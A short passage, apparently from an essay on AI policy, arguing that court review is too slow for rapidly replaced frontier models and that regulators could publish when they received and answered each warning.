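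The delays in these examples would also defeat much of the purpose. Five years after a meeting about a frontier model, the company will have replaced the model many times. If a court sends a decision back after two years, few people will still use the product, although the ruling could affect how the agency handles the next one. The reader who can demand a second answer about a particular model must be able to do so within weeks, which favours an expert panel or a legislative committee over a judge.

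Unanswered warnings are the easiest problem to fix. A regulator that published a yearly count of alerts could add the dates it received and answered each one. Half of the replies to coroners were missing for years before anyone counted them.
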